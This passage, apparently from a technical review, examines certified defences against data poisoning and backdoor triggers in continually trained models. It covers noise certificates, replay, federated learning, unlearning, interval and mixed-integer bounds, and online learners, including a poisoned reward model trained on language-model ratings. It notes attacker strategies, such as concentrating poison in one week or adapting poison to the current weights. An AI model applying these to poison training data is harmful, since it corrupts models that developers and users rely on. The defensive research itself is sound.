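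The number of poisoned samples the certificate covers also depends on when they arrive. It covers 1,082 at two a week, but only 46 if they all arrive in the same week. An attacker limited only in the total number of samples should therefore insert them all in one week, and the certificate is far more useful to a developer who can enforce a weekly limit than to one who can only enforce a total.

The calculation so far covers poisoned training data but not the trigger. *Provable Robustness* also adds noise to the test input and combines both sources of noise in one certificate. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each pixel, a trigger of Euclidean size $\rho$ has an influence of $\rho/\sigma$, whose square is added to the sum once. For $\rho=\sigma=1$, the certificate then covers 441 weeks instead of 541. The three-by-three white square has size 3, so with $\sigma=1$ its influence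 exceeds the limit of 2.33 even without poisoned training data. Raising $\sigma$ to 2 would in theory give 316 weeks, but pixel values only run from 0 to 1, and with that much noise few digits would get 99% of the votes.

### What replay costs

Suppose the attacker inserts two samples in week 1 and then stops, and the learner never trains on them again. Each later update starts from the poisoned weights and uses only clean data. Dong and colleagues prove that no further processing of a result, random or not, makes it easier to tell which dataset produced it. The influence is at most 0.1 after week 1, so it is still at most 0.1 after week 1,000. This holds even if clean training strengthens the backdoor, because the bound limits every difference between the poisoned and the clean model. However, the bound doesn't shrink as the backdoor fades.

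This argument fails under replay, because the learner trains on replayed samples again. If it replays all past data every week, the same two samples have an influence of 0.1 in every update, and their total influence grows as $0.1\sqrt{T}$ even though the attacker did nothing after week 1.

With an attacker who inserts two samples every week, full replay is much more costly. The data for week $t$ then contains $2t$ poisoned samples, with an influence of $0.1\,t$, and the total is

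$$0.1\sqrt{1^2+2^2+\dots+T^2}=0.1\sqrt{\frac{T(T+1)(2T+1)}{6}}.$$

This is 2.25 after 11 weeks and 2.55 after 12, so the certificate covers 11 weeks instead of 541. The table lists the number of weeks covered for other vote shares and for a learner that trains on only the latest five weeks of data.

| Vote share | No replay | Latest five weeks | Full replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 541 | 24 | 11 |
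| 0.90 | 164 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 45 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.60 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

These figures are for a developer who keeps the noise fixed relative to the maximum length of one sample's gradient. As the replayed data grows, the developer divides the noisy sum by more samples, so the noise in the averaged gradient falls, to an eleventh of its week 1 level by week 11.

If the developer instead keeps the noise in the averaged gradient constant, each sample's influence in week $t$ falls to $0.05/t$. The $2t$ poisoned samples then have a combined influence of 0.1 every week, because their share of the data stays the same, and the certificate again covers 541 weeks. However, the developer gives up the more precise gradients that a growing dataset would otherwise provide.

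As with voting, a poisoned sample can displace a clean one from a fixed-size replay store, so the developer must count two differences for each poisoned sample in the store.

### Can noise erase old poison?

When squared influences are added up in this way, poison from ten years ago counts as much as poison from last week. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves a bound for federated learning on the poison's effect that can shrink over later rounds. After every round, the server scales the weights down if their overall length exceeds a limit $\rho$, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each weight. The bound applies when the malicious clients all attack in the same round and every later round is clean.

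The proof compares the distribution of the final model with what it would have been without the attack, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If the attack moves the weights by at most $\Delta$, this divergence is at most

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\prod_{t}\left(2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right)-1\right),$$

with one factor for each clean round $t$ after the attack.

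The factor $2\Phi(\rho/\sigma)-1$ is the share of two Gaussian distributions that does not overlap when their centers are $2\rho$ apart. Clipping keeps the weights in a ball of radius $\rho$, so any two sets of weights are at most $2\rho$ apart. Adding noise turns each set into a Gaussian distribution centered on it, and where the two distributions overlap, the same noisy weights could have come from either set. The factor is correct, although an earlier formula in the paper's appendix leaves out a 2 that the proof needs and uses.

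How fast the bound shrinks depends almost entirely on the noise. The last column of the table gives the typical length of the noise vector, as a multiple of the clipping limit, for a simple digit classifier with 7,840 weights.

| Noise per weight, relative to the limit | Factor per clean round | Clean rounds to halve the bound | Total noise, relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.68 | 2 | 89 |
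| One half | 0.95 | 15 | 44 |
| One fifth | 0.9999994 | 1.2 million | 18 |
| 1/200 | 1 to thousands of decimal places | more than $10^{8000}$ | 0.4 |

If the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation equal to the clipping limit, the bound halves in two rounds, but the noise vector is 89 times as long as the longest weight vector that clipping allows. At one fifth of that standard deviation, the noise vector is still about 18 times as long, and the bound takes about 23,000 years of weekly updates to halve.

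Xie and colleagues trained linear classifiers on digits, letters and loan records, normally with the noise set to 0.01 and the clipping limit to 2 or more. More training rounds did not increase the largest certified radius, and the timing of the attack made little difference. They attributed the lack of growth to numerical issues in computing $\Phi$, but exact arithmetic would not have helped, because the true factor is so close to 1 that no feasible number of rounds would noticeably increase the radius. The distance between the poisoned and clean models did fall over the clean rounds, so the attack's effect was fading, but the certificate did not capture this.

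The factor applies to everything the model has learned, which is a stronger reason to doubt this route. Suppose the digit 8 appears only in week 3 and the noise equals the clipping limit. After ten more rounds, the distributions of the models trained with and without week 3 overlap by at least 97.8%, because $0.68^{10}$ is about 0.022. The model trained on eights can therefore be at most 2.2 percentage points better at recognising them, on average, than the one trained without them. Replaying eights would help, but the learner may also replay poisoned samples, and then the later rounds are not clean.

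With that much noise, even an attacker who poisons every week could not build up influence without limit. If each week's poison has an influence of 0.1, it changes the probability of any outcome by at most 0.04, and earlier changes shrink by the factor $c$ every week. The total change never exceeds

$$\frac{0.04}{1-c},$$

or about 0.13 for $c=0.68$, so a vote share of 0.99 could never fall below 0.86. For noise at one fifth of the limit, the same formula gives about 70,000, which is useless as a bound on a probability. Xie and colleagues suggest extending their analysis to repeated attacks but do not work it out.

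The experiments show a loss of accuracy at much lower noise levels. When Xie and colleagues raised the training noise, they could certify larger radii, but accuracy fell. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) found that noise strong enough to stop a backdoor in most rounds reduced the model's accuracy on the main task by nearly half.

The attack in these experiments also differs from the one the certificate covers. The malicious clients added a small pattern to their images and changed the labels to the target class. The formula Xie and colleagues use to calculate the radius assumes that the labels stay the same. Their general theorem allows label changes, but the reported radii cover attackers who alter only the inputs.

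### An attacker who watches the model

Dong and colleagues' theorem for adding up influence allows each training step to depend on the results of earlier steps, but it assumes the dataset is fixed from the start. An adaptive attacker's poison depends on the models released so far, and therefore on the noise.

Privacy researchers call this problem continual observation. The algorithm receives a stream of data and releases a result at every step, and the privacy guarantee has to cover the whole sequence of results. In *Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Differential Privacy under Continual Observation*, Bun, Gaboardi and Wagaman (2026) compare streams fixed in advance with streams that an adversary chooses step by step. They cite a proof that an algorithm satisfying pure differential privacy, which limits every change in probability to a constant factor, on fixed streams also satisfies it on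 adaptive ones. The more common approximate version also permits a small probability of failure, which an adaptive adversary can raise to certainty.

For example, an algorithm could publish a long random code and later reveal its private data if an incoming record matches the code. An adversary who had to fix the stream in advance would almost never guess the code, but an adaptive adversary can copy it. Gaussian noise gives only approximate privacy, so a proof for fixed streams does not rule out this kind of failure.

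In the running example, the weekly learner's limit of 541 weeks also holds against an adaptive attacker if each update has an influence of at most 0.1 whatever happened before and the developer draws fresh noise every time. In week 40, the attacker picks two samples based on the previous 39 models. Whatever those models are, the samples have an influence of at most 0.1, which is all that adding up influence step by step requires. The argument would fail for a learner that reuses noise from earlier updates or reacts to particular inputs, as in the example with the code.

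The standard definition of adaptive privacy covers only one poisoned sample in the whole stream, so it doesn't quite describe this attacker. In the game in *Differentially Private Continual Release of Histograms and Related Queries* (2023), the adversary may submit two alternative records at exactly one step, and must not be able to tell which one the algorithm received. *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* (2024) generalises the definition to sequences of such pairs under any stated condition, such as "at most two pairs a week".

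An algorithm that stays private may still become inaccurate when the adversary is adaptive. Bun and colleagues construct a task in which the algorithm must keep releasing vectors that are slightly correlated with some private data and almost uncorrelated with everything else in the stream. If the stream is fixed in advance, a private algorithm can release the same noisy copy of the data repeatedly and stay accurate for a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length of the vectors. Against an adaptive adversary, every algorithm with a certain level of privacy becomes inaccurate after a constant number of steps. The task is artificial, and they ask whether a more natural one exists. *Differentially Private Continual Release with Relative Error* (2026) also finds a gap between fixed and adaptive streams, for a different problem.

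A loss of accuracy matters for a certificate because it lowers the vote share. An adaptive attacker who can't break the bound might still make the models disagree so often that few predictions qualify for a certificate.

### Votes without a rerun

All of these calculations need the vote share $p$, which is taken over complete training histories with different noise. If the model is trained only once, the developer can estimate $p$ by retraining many times. With a continual learner, each retraining would mean repeating the whole stream, and the old data often no longer exists.

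The developer could instead run many copies of the learner side by side from the first week, all on the same data but each with its own noise. The developer would need 688 copies, all in agreement, to establish a vote share of at least 0.99 with an error probability of 0.001. With 100 copies in agreement, the developer could claim a share of only 0.933, and the certificate in the running example would cover 225 weeks instead of 541.

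Starting the copies later doesn't work. If they all branch from one model in week 30, they share the noise of the first 30 weeks, along with any backdoor the noise failed to hide. They may then agree because they all contain the same backdoor.

If an adaptive attacker can see some of the copies and chooses the poison accordingly, the copies no longer vote independently, because the noise in one affects the data that all of them receive. The usual formulas for estimating a share from a sample then don't apply. The 541-week limit on influence remains valid, but the developer would need another way to establish $p$.

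A developer who deploys a single noisy model can still make a weaker claim. If training on clean data would give a particular input the right label with probability 0.99, then after 100 weeks of poisoning, with a total influence of at most 1, that probability is still at least 0.91. This bound applies to the average over all the noise the developer might have drawn, but the attacker faces one particular model and can search for inputs on which it fails.

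Xie and colleagues avoid repeated training runs by training one model and making 1,000 noisy copies of it at the end. This takes little enough compute for a live stream, but their proof doesn't match this procedure. The bound with the shrinking factor compares distributions over all the noise in training, whereas the copies differ only in the noise added at the end.

For the convex losses that Xie and colleagues assume, a different argument, not in the paper, closes the gap. If the poisoned and the clean model go through the same later rounds with the same noise, neither small gradient steps nor clipping can move them further apart. The final models therefore differ by at most $\Delta$, and copies of one model are enough for a certificate if their noise is as large as the noise in the attack round. This certificate omits the shrinking factor, which was 1 in the default experiments. The argument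 fails for neural networks because small differences between two networks can grow during later training.

### Removing poison that someone has found

A developer who learns which data was poisoned does not have to wait for its influence to fade. Certified unlearning changes the weights so that the model is provably close to one trained without the poisoned data, usually adding noise to hide the remaining difference. In a continual learner, the developer also has to undo the data's effect on every later update.

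*The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) develops a theory for this case and measures success by the model's excess error after unlearning. It splits this error into the part that continual learning causes anyway and the part that imperfect unlearning adds. In the proofs, removing a task means tracing its original effect on the weights through each later update. In the one-weight model described earlier, each clean update keeps a fraction $r$ of a displacement, so to undo a displacement from $k$ updates ago, the developer would subtract $r^k$ times the original displacement.

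This requires a good estimate of $r$. Suppose the true value is 0.9 and the developer uses 0.89. About 3% of the original displacement remains after 15 updates and 0.2% after 50, because ordinary forgetting has removed most of it. If the true value is 1 and the developer uses 0.99, 14% remains after 15 updates and 39% after 50. Errors in unlearning therefore build up in the directions that later training hardly changes, where a durable backdoor is most likely to be.

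*The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* adapts two methods. One uses the Hessian, the matrix describing the loss's curvature, to estimate how later updates changed the old effect. The other uses only gradients and leaves a larger unlearning error, but it needs almost no extra storage. The paper proposes combining them to save storage while maintaining performance after unlearning. For a developer who keeps little old data, storage may well determine which method is feasible.

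The timing of the bad data also matters for uncertified unlearning. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) fine-tuned copies of a language model on the same four datasets, changing only the position of the dataset to be removed later. The same unlearning procedure then led to very different outcomes, and it worked most slowly when that dataset had come last. The study does not cover certified methods.

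Suppose an investigation in the running example finds all the poison from the first 300 weeks, and unlearning removes it completely. Then the developer can drop those weeks from the sum of squares, and without replay the certificate extends from week 541 to week 841. If the investigation misses one sample a week, the influence in each of those weeks is 0.05 instead of 0.1, so the 300 weeks add as much to the sum as 75 fully poisoned weeks, and the certificate ends in week 766. But the developer would need a proven limit on how many samples the investigation missed, which the filters described earlier do not provide.

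## Bounding every set of weights an attacker could produce

Voting splits the data among many models, and noise certificates need many noisy training runs. A developer can instead train a single model almost as usual and calculate how far any attack within the budget could have moved its weights. If the model gives an input the same label for every set of weights within that range, no such attack can change the label.

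*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) bounds the weights an attacker could produce by keeping a lower and an upper limit for every weight throughout training. The resulting weights lie between these limits whichever poisoned dataset the attacker chooses. The running time is typically less than twice that of ordinary training.

### One training step

In ordinary training, each step takes a batch of samples, computes each sample's gradient, and moves the weights against the average gradient. Abstract Gradient Training does the same arithmetic with intervals. Suppose earlier poisoned samples could have left a weight anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The next batch has four samples, and the attacker may have replaced one of them.

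The developer first bounds each sample's gradient by running the sample forwards and backwards through the network with intervals in place of the weights. Every operation then returns an interval containing all possible results. Suppose the four gradients for this weight lie in [0.1, 0.3], [0.2, 0.4], [−0.2, 0] and [0.3, 0.5].

Next comes the attacker's contribution. A replaced sample could have an enormous gradient, so the training procedure clips every entry of every sample's gradient to lie between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. To make the average as large as possible, the attacker would remove the sample with the smallest upper limit and insert one with gradient $\kappa$. For a batch of $b$ samples with $n$ replacements, the largest possible average is

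$$\Delta_U=\frac{1}{b}\Bigl(\text{the sum of the } b-n \text{ largest upper limits}+n\kappa\Bigr),$$

and the smallest, $\Delta_L$, follows in the same way from the lower limits. With $\kappa=1$, the average in the example lies between −0.225 and 0.55.

Finally, the developer widens the interval. With a learning rate of 0.1, the lower limit falls to $0.9-0.1\times0.55=0.845$ and the upper limit rises to $1.1+0.1\times0.225=1.1225$. The width grows from 0.2 to 0.2775. Of this increase, 0.02 would have occurred even with a clean batch, because the gradients depend on a weight that earlier poison had already made uncertain.

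For a learning rate $\alpha$, the attacker adds at least $2\alpha\kappa n/b$ to the width, which depends on the poisoned share of the batch rather than the number of poisoned samples. If the attacker can only alter samples slightly, the developer doesn't need clipping and can instead bound each gradient over all permitted versions of the sample, then add up the $n$ largest effects.

After the last step, the developer runs a test input through the network using the final intervals. The prediction is certified if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class. For a backdoor certificate, the developer also replaces the test input with an interval that contains every permitted trigger. PECAN also bounds the effect of triggers, but for one fixed set of weights at a time.

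The proof requires that the initial weights, data order and settings such as the learning rate be the same with and without the attack. An inserted sample must not push later samples into different batches. Since training is then deterministic, the certificate also covers an adaptive attacker.

### Budgets and certified results

The budget $n$ applies to each batch separately, so a certificate for $n=2$ covers two replaced samples in every batch, which can be far more than two in the whole dataset. Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on four larger tasks.

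| Data | Trained part | Batch size | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use, 2.05 million records | Network with 50 hidden neurons | 10,000 | 1 |
| Handwritten digits, 60,000 images | Linear classifier on 32 features | 60,000 | 3 |
| Retinal scans, 97,477 images | Final dense layer of a small image network | 6,000 | 2 |
| Driving video, 31,573 frames | Dense layers of a steering network | 10,000 | 2 |

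On the electricity data, the bound on prediction error was still informative when the attacker could slightly alter all 10,000 samples in a batch. It became weaker for wider and deeper networks and for smaller batches.

In the digit experiment, the attacker could change only labels. Each batch was the entire training set, so three passes amounted to three training steps. The method computed its certificates in a few seconds, while Levine and Feizi's vote of 3,000 models took about 20 hours. But the vote gave stronger guarantees at every budget tested.

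The retinal experiment is the closest to a continual learner. Sosnin and colleagues trained a network to tell normal scans from abnormal ones, leaving out the rarest abnormality, and then fine-tuned its last layer with that abnormality making up half of every batch. When the attacker could only change labels, about 600 wrong labels per batch reduced the certified accuracy to the accuracy before fine-tuning. When the attacker could alter pixels, changing about 500 images by slightly more than 0.02 had the same effect. Beyond these budgets, the developer can't prove that the updated model is better than the old one.

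The backdoor results were much weaker. When pixels in the test image could change by up to 0.009, certified accuracy on this two-class task fell below 50% even with no poisoned training data, so most of the difficulty here comes from the trigger. The network had also been trained specifically to be less sensitive to such changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.009 is about two of the 255 steps between black and white, whereas the white square in the earlier example changes black pixels by 1.

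In the driving experiment, the attacker could slightly alter the recorded steering angles. The certified error grew with the number of altered angles and was very sensitive to the size of the alterations.

Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often needed larger batches or fewer passes over the data. The usual loss function for multi-class classification also produces loose intervals. These restrictions are awkward for a learner that is meant to keep training.

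### Solving for the exact worst case

Intervals include many sets of weights that no attack can produce. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by writing the attack, the training and the test as one optimisation problem. The problem is a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers and others can take any value within their limits. A yes-or-no variable for each sample records whether the attacker changed it. Other variables represent the weights at every step, and equations that express the training rules connect these variables.

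A solver then searches for the most damaging attack, tracking the worst one found so far and a proven limit on the damage any attack can do. When the damage from the worst attack found equals that limit, the exact worst case is known. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid certificate.

This approach scales poorly. The 2026 experiments used linear models and training sets of 80, 100 and 320 samples. Given an hour per problem, the solver could prove the exact worst case for up to five flipped labels out of 100. For six or more, it produced a valid but inexact bound. The existing interval and relaxation methods had a certified accuracy of 0% in all these experiments, which Sosnin and colleagues attribute to the small datasets. They explain how to add a trigger to the problem but report no backdoor experiment.

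The 2025 study compared intervals with exact solutions. It used a model with ten parameters, 128 training samples and 14 training steps, and let the attacker flip one label. The table gives the total width of the final intervals. When the solver handled the steps in groups, it passed an interval for each weight from one group to the next.

| Method | Steps solved together | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
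| Interval arithmetic | 1 | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Mixed-integer program | 1 | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| Mixed-integer program | 5 | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Mixed-integer program | 14 | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Sosnin and colleagues also trained a model for every possible label flip and found that some flip reached each limit in the last row. Interval arithmetic therefore made the intervals about 22 times too wide. Solving each step exactly still left them 13 times too wide, so more than half of the excess comes from keeping only a separate interval for each weight between steps.

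For a continual learner, the exact program would need to include every sample and step since training began. It would grow with every update, and the developer may have deleted the old data. Solving it for only the latest steps keeps it small, but intervals must then represent the effect of all earlier training.

### From one update to the next

A developer can extend Abstract Gradient Training to a continual learner by using the final intervals of one update as the initial intervals of the next. If the intervals after week 39 contain the weights that any permitted attack could produce, the calculation for week 40 covers every permitted attack on all 40 weeks. The general formulation by Sosnin and colleagues allows training to start from a set of possible weights, but their fine-tuning experiments start from one trusted model and cover a single update.

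The developer only has to store two numbers per weight and does not need the old data, but with replay, $n$ must include poisoned samples in storage. In the running example, a batch that combines the latest five weeks could contain ten poisoned samples. The choice of samples to replay also must not depend on the model, because otherwise an attack could change which clean samples enter a batch.

How long such a certificate lasts depends on how fast the intervals grow. This can be calculated for the one-weight model, in which each update keeps a fraction $r$ of old differences, though the calculation is not from a published study. If $s_t$ is the width of the range the weight could lie in after update $t$, in units of the width that one week's poison adds, then $s_t=r\,s_{t-1}+1$. As before, the width grows steadily for $r=1$ and levels off for $r<1$, at 10 for $r=0.9$.

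The interval method cannot reproduce this levelling off. It lowers the lower limit using the largest possible gradient and raises the upper limit using the smallest, so the width can never shrink. Suppose each update is a single gradient step that moves the weight a tenth of the way towards its best value $w^*$ for clean data:

$$w_t=w_{t-1}-0.1\,(w_{t-1}-w^*).$$

Each step brings any two possible values of the weight a tenth closer together. But interval arithmetic treats the two appearances of $w_{t-1}$ as if they could differ, and combines the lowest weight with the gradient at the highest weight. The width carried over from the previous step then grows by a tenth, so $r$ is 1.1 instead of 0.9.

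| Weekly updates | True width, no pull ($r=1$) | True width, pull of a tenth ($r=0.9$) | Interval method, pull of a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.5 | 16 |
| 52 | 52 | 10 | 1,410 |
| 104 | 104 | 10 | 202,000 |

If a prediction is safe up to a width of 20, the learner with a pull of a tenth is safe forever, but its interval certificate lasts only 11 weeks. Removing the pull would extend the certificate to 20 weeks, because the intervals would then be exact.

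The intervals keep growing even after the attacker stops. After one poisoned update and 51 clean ones, less than half a per cent of the original difference remains, but the interval is 129 times its initial width. A noise certificate does better here, because clean updates without replay can't increase the poison's influence.

For one weight, interval arithmetic gives the right bounds if the step is written as $0.9\,w_{t-1}+0.1\,w^*$, because the old weight then appears only once. In a neural network, each gradient depends on many weights in a complicated way, so the step generally can't be rewritten like this.

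Networks add another source of excess width because each weight has its own interval. Suppose poison can move two weights anywhere between −1 and 1, but always by the same amount. If the model's output is the difference between them, the attacker can't change it. Separate intervals also allow one weight to be 1 while the other is −1, so the calculated output ranges from −2 to 2. This error carries into the next gradients and widens the intervals further. The method also chooses the worst samples to replace separately for each weight, although a real attacker must choose the same samples for all of them.

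The usual penalty against forgetting doesn't help, because it pulls the weights towards those of the previous update, which may be poisoned too. It can even widen the intervals, because interval arithmetic treats the old and new weights as independent, although they are identical when the update begins.

A penalty that pulls towards fixed, trusted weights would shrink the intervals. In the one-weight model, with clean loss $\tfrac{a}{2}(w-w^*)^2$ and a penalty of strength $\lambda$ towards a trusted value, each gradient step multiplies the old width by

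$$1-\alpha\lambda+\alpha a,$$

provided that $\alpha\lambda\le 1$ and the developer applies the pull directly to the weight. The width levels off only if $\lambda>a$. But then the learner settles less than halfway between the trusted value and the best value for the new data. The guarantee lasts because the learner gives up more than half of what it could have learned. A more accurate way of bounding the gradients would allow a weaker penalty.

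### Certified against triggers, with clean training data

Interval methods have already produced certificates for continual learners, but only against changes to test inputs. In *SHIELD*, Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) train one network, called a hypernetwork, to generate the weights of each task's classifier from a short list of numbers specific to that task. A penalty discourages changes to earlier tasks' classifiers during later training.

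During training, SHIELD represents each image as an interval in which every pixel can change by up to $\varepsilon$. The loss depends on the worst scores within this interval, so training favours classifiers whose predictions the developer can certify. To stop the intervals from growing too much inside the network, it also trains on blends of two images and uses smaller intervals for nearly even blends.

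Krukowski and colleagues call a model certifiably robust up to task $t$ if every sample from the first $t$ tasks keeps its correct label under any permitted change. Their argument that SHIELD achieves this assumes that training reduces both the worst-case loss and the penalty. The penalty discourages changes to old classifiers but does not prevent them, so the developer has to recheck each input after every update.

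On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, SHIELD reached 67% accuracy on unchanged images and 63% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks on test images. The best earlier method scored 67% and 37%. These figures measure performance against particular attacks and are not certified accuracies. Krukowski and colleagues also report that, for the best models from a single random seed, accuracy with an interval proof closely matched ordinary accuracy on four benchmarks.

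The supplement to *SHIELD* includes a test with 40 tasks of five classes each. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 52%, compared with 46% for a hypernetwork without interval training, again from a single seed. In all these tests, the model was given the identity of the task each image came from. When it had to infer the task on CIFAR-100, accuracy dropped to 23% on unchanged images and 15% under attack.

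SHIELD assumes clean training data. Its check that a label is protected remains valid for a poisoned model, but the poison may already have made that label wrong. The permitted changes are also tiny, with $\varepsilon=0.005$ in training on CIFAR-100.

### Combining the two proofs

A joint certificate would require propagating intervals through both networks, because poison in any update could change the hypernetwork's weights and therefore the classifier it generates for every task. The developer would bound the hypernetwork's weights, use those bounds to bound the classifier's weights, and then test the resulting range of classifiers against an interval of possible images.

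SHIELD's training procedure would also have to change. On the photograph benchmarks, it normalises each batch using averages over all the samples in the batch, so one poisoned sample can alter every other sample's gradient. Abstract Gradient Training accounts for direct effects on only $n$ gradients. Blending causes a similar problem, because one poisoned image can enter several blended ones, and all of them would have to be included in $n$. SHIELD also lowers its learning rate when validation accuracy stops improving, whereas the proof for poisoned data needs a schedule fixed in advance.

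Training length is probably the biggest obstacle. SHIELD takes 5,000 steps per task on its digit benchmarks, compared with three in the digit experiment on poisoned labels. If the intervals grew by only 0.1% per step, they would be about 148 times as wide after one task, even without new poison.

It would be easier to freeze a trusted image network and certify only a small final layer, with few training steps per update. The retinal experiment did this for one update, with weak results against triggers. Extending it to many updates would require tighter bounds on the effect of triggers and intervals that stop growing.

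## Online learners facing an attacker who reacts

An attacker who watches a model learn can choose each poisoned sample to suit the model's current weights. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) found that attacks designed for a stream of data did significantly better than attacks that ignored the order of the samples. *Online Data Poisoning Attack* (2019) treated the attacker's choices as a control problem and found that an attacker who did not know the clean data's distribution did almost as well as one who knew it in advance.

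Some of the certificates described so far cover an attacker who reacts, but interval bounds widen at every step and the total influence in a noise certificate keeps growing. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds the average damage over an endless training run. Hu and Duan work out when the damage to a continual learner shrinks to zero.

### Training as a process the attacker steers

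In Bose and colleagues' model, the learner receives one sample $z_t$ at a time and updates its weights by a fixed rule, $w_{t+1}=F(w_t,z_t)$. The attacker supplies the sample with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise it comes from the clean data. The attacker sees all the weights so far and can pick any sample from a permitted set, such as all feature vectors up to a certain length.

The next weights depend only on the current weights, the attacker's choice and chance. This makes training a Markov decision process, the standard model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. The attacker wants to maximise the long-run average of some loss $\ell(w_t)$, for example the model's error on inputs the attacker cares about.

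The budget here is a rate, so the total number of poisoned samples has no limit. If 2,000 samples arrive each week in the running example, two poisoned ones correspond to $\varepsilon=0.001$. A certificate for that rate still wouldn't quite cover the example's attacker, who can choose when in the week to insert them, because Bose and colleagues assume the attacker can insert samples only at random times.

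### A bound on the long-run average

The certificate uses a function $\lambda$ that assigns a number to every possible set of weights. Bose and colleagues prove that for any such function, the attacker's average loss is at most

$$\sup_{w,\,z}\;\Bigl\{\ell(w)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lambda(w')\bigr]-\lambda(w)\Bigr\},$$

where $w'$ is the next set of weights if the attacker's choice is $z$. The supremum is the largest value over all weights and all permitted poisoned samples.

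It helps to think of $\lambda(w)$ as a measure of how much future damage the weights $w$ make possible. The expression in braces is the loss now plus the expected change in that measure. Suppose it never exceeds $c$. Adding up $T$ steps, all the intermediate values of $\lambda$ cancel, which leaves

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[\ell(w_t)]\;\le\;c+\frac{\lambda(w_1)-\mathbb{E}[\lambda(w_{T+1})]}{T}.$$

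If $\lambda$ is bounded, the last term vanishes as $T$ grows. Bose and colleagues reach the same result through linear programming duality, which also shows that, under some technical conditions, the best choice of $\lambda$ gives the exact worst case. Searching over all functions is impractical, so they restrict $\lambda$ to quadratic functions.

One of their two applications is estimating an average. The learner moves its estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards each new sample:

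$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta)\,w_t+\eta\, z_t.$$

As an example not taken from the paper, suppose clean samples have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, $\eta=0.01$, and the attacker supplies 2% of samples, each between −10 and 10. Without an attack, the average squared error is 0.005. An attacker who always submits 10 raises it to 0.055. An adaptive attacker might do better by submitting −10 whenever the estimate happens to be below zero, but by the theorem with $\lambda(w)=82w^2$, no strategy can raise the error above 0.0662.

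In this example, the limit even holds at every step. If the expected squared error is $e$ now, it is at most

$$0.9801\,e+0.00396\sqrt{e}+0.000298$$

after the next sample, and this stays below 0.0662 as long as $e$ does. The general theorem covers only the long-run average.

Bose and colleagues also let the learner add random noise to each update. In tests on 20-dimensional data, they chose the noise by minimising a combination of the clean error and the certificate. They report much lower error under attack with this noise than without it. This is puzzling, because noise can only raise the bound in their formula. The update is linear, so independent noise adds its own variance to the error without reducing the attacker's influence. The improvement may reflect how the simulated attacker behaved. The printed formula also contains a sign error that leaves it with no valid solution. The error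 is easy to correct and does not affect the example above.

### Linear classifiers and human ratings

The other application is a linear classifier with two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and feature vectors $x$ of length at most 1. It uses the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y\,w^\top x)$, which is at least 1 whenever the classifier predicts the wrong label. At each update, the learner multiplies its weights by $1-\eta\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the strength of regularisation, and then moves them towards the new sample unless that sample has zero loss.

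The shrinking keeps the length of $w$ below $1/\sigma$, so poison cannot build up without limit. It works like the pull towards fixed, trusted weights that stopped intervals from growing, with zero as the trusted value. It also makes the learner forget. Shrinking alone halves the effect of an old sample in about 2,300 updates with the strongest settings that Bose and colleagues tried, and in 4.6 million with the weakest.

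To compute the certificate, the method treats poisoned samples that move the weights separately from those that don't. It uses a variable that is 0 or 1 to represent whether each clean sample moves the weights, then allows any value in between to make the problem convex. It also replaces products of unknowns with linear bounds. Both simplifications can loosen the certificate, but it remains valid.

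The calculation needs the distribution of clean data, which an online learner doesn't know in advance. Bose and colleagues therefore choose the learning rate and regularisation on related tasks, by minimising the average of the clean loss plus a multiple of the certificate. For a learner that has to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, they use other pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9. The new learner can use these settings, but a proof for the new task still requires clean data from that task.

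The experiments used digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10, with 30 features from a fixed pretrained network and poisoning rates of 1% to 5%. Two of the three attacks used the current weights to choose each sample. At every rate, the strongest attack caused less loss than the certificate allowed, and the true worst case lies between those two losses.

Bose and colleagues also applied the method to HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings of language-model responses. Developers use such ratings to train a reward model, which then scores responses during further training of a language model. Poisoned ratings could therefore affect every later version. The reward model was again linear, with 30 features, and learned ratings for helpfulness and correctness. When the learning rate and regularisation were poorly chosen, the certificates were high and the attacks did more damage. The ratings run from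 0 to 4, and Bose and colleagues rescaled them to between −1 and 1 and multiplied the features by them. A middle rating of 2 becomes 0, so its loss is 1 whatever the weights are, and the model learns nothing from it.

### When the error cannot shrink to zero

Hu and Duan set the more demanding goal of making the excess loss converge to zero as tasks accumulate. They distinguish attacks by size and pattern, as well as by the number of poisoned tasks. An attack is bounded if the limit on the squared change to a poisoned task's data grows more slowly than the number of tasks $T$, and unbounded if it grows at least in proportion to $T$. An attack is shifted if the changes push the data in some direction on average, and non-shifted if they average to zero.

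| Poisoned tasks | Size of each attack | Pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of all tasks | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Fixed share of all tasks | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee of convergence |
| Fixed number | Unbounded | Either | Converges with task-to-task verification |
| Fixed share of all tasks | Bounded | Non-shifted | Converges, faster with a tailored penalty |

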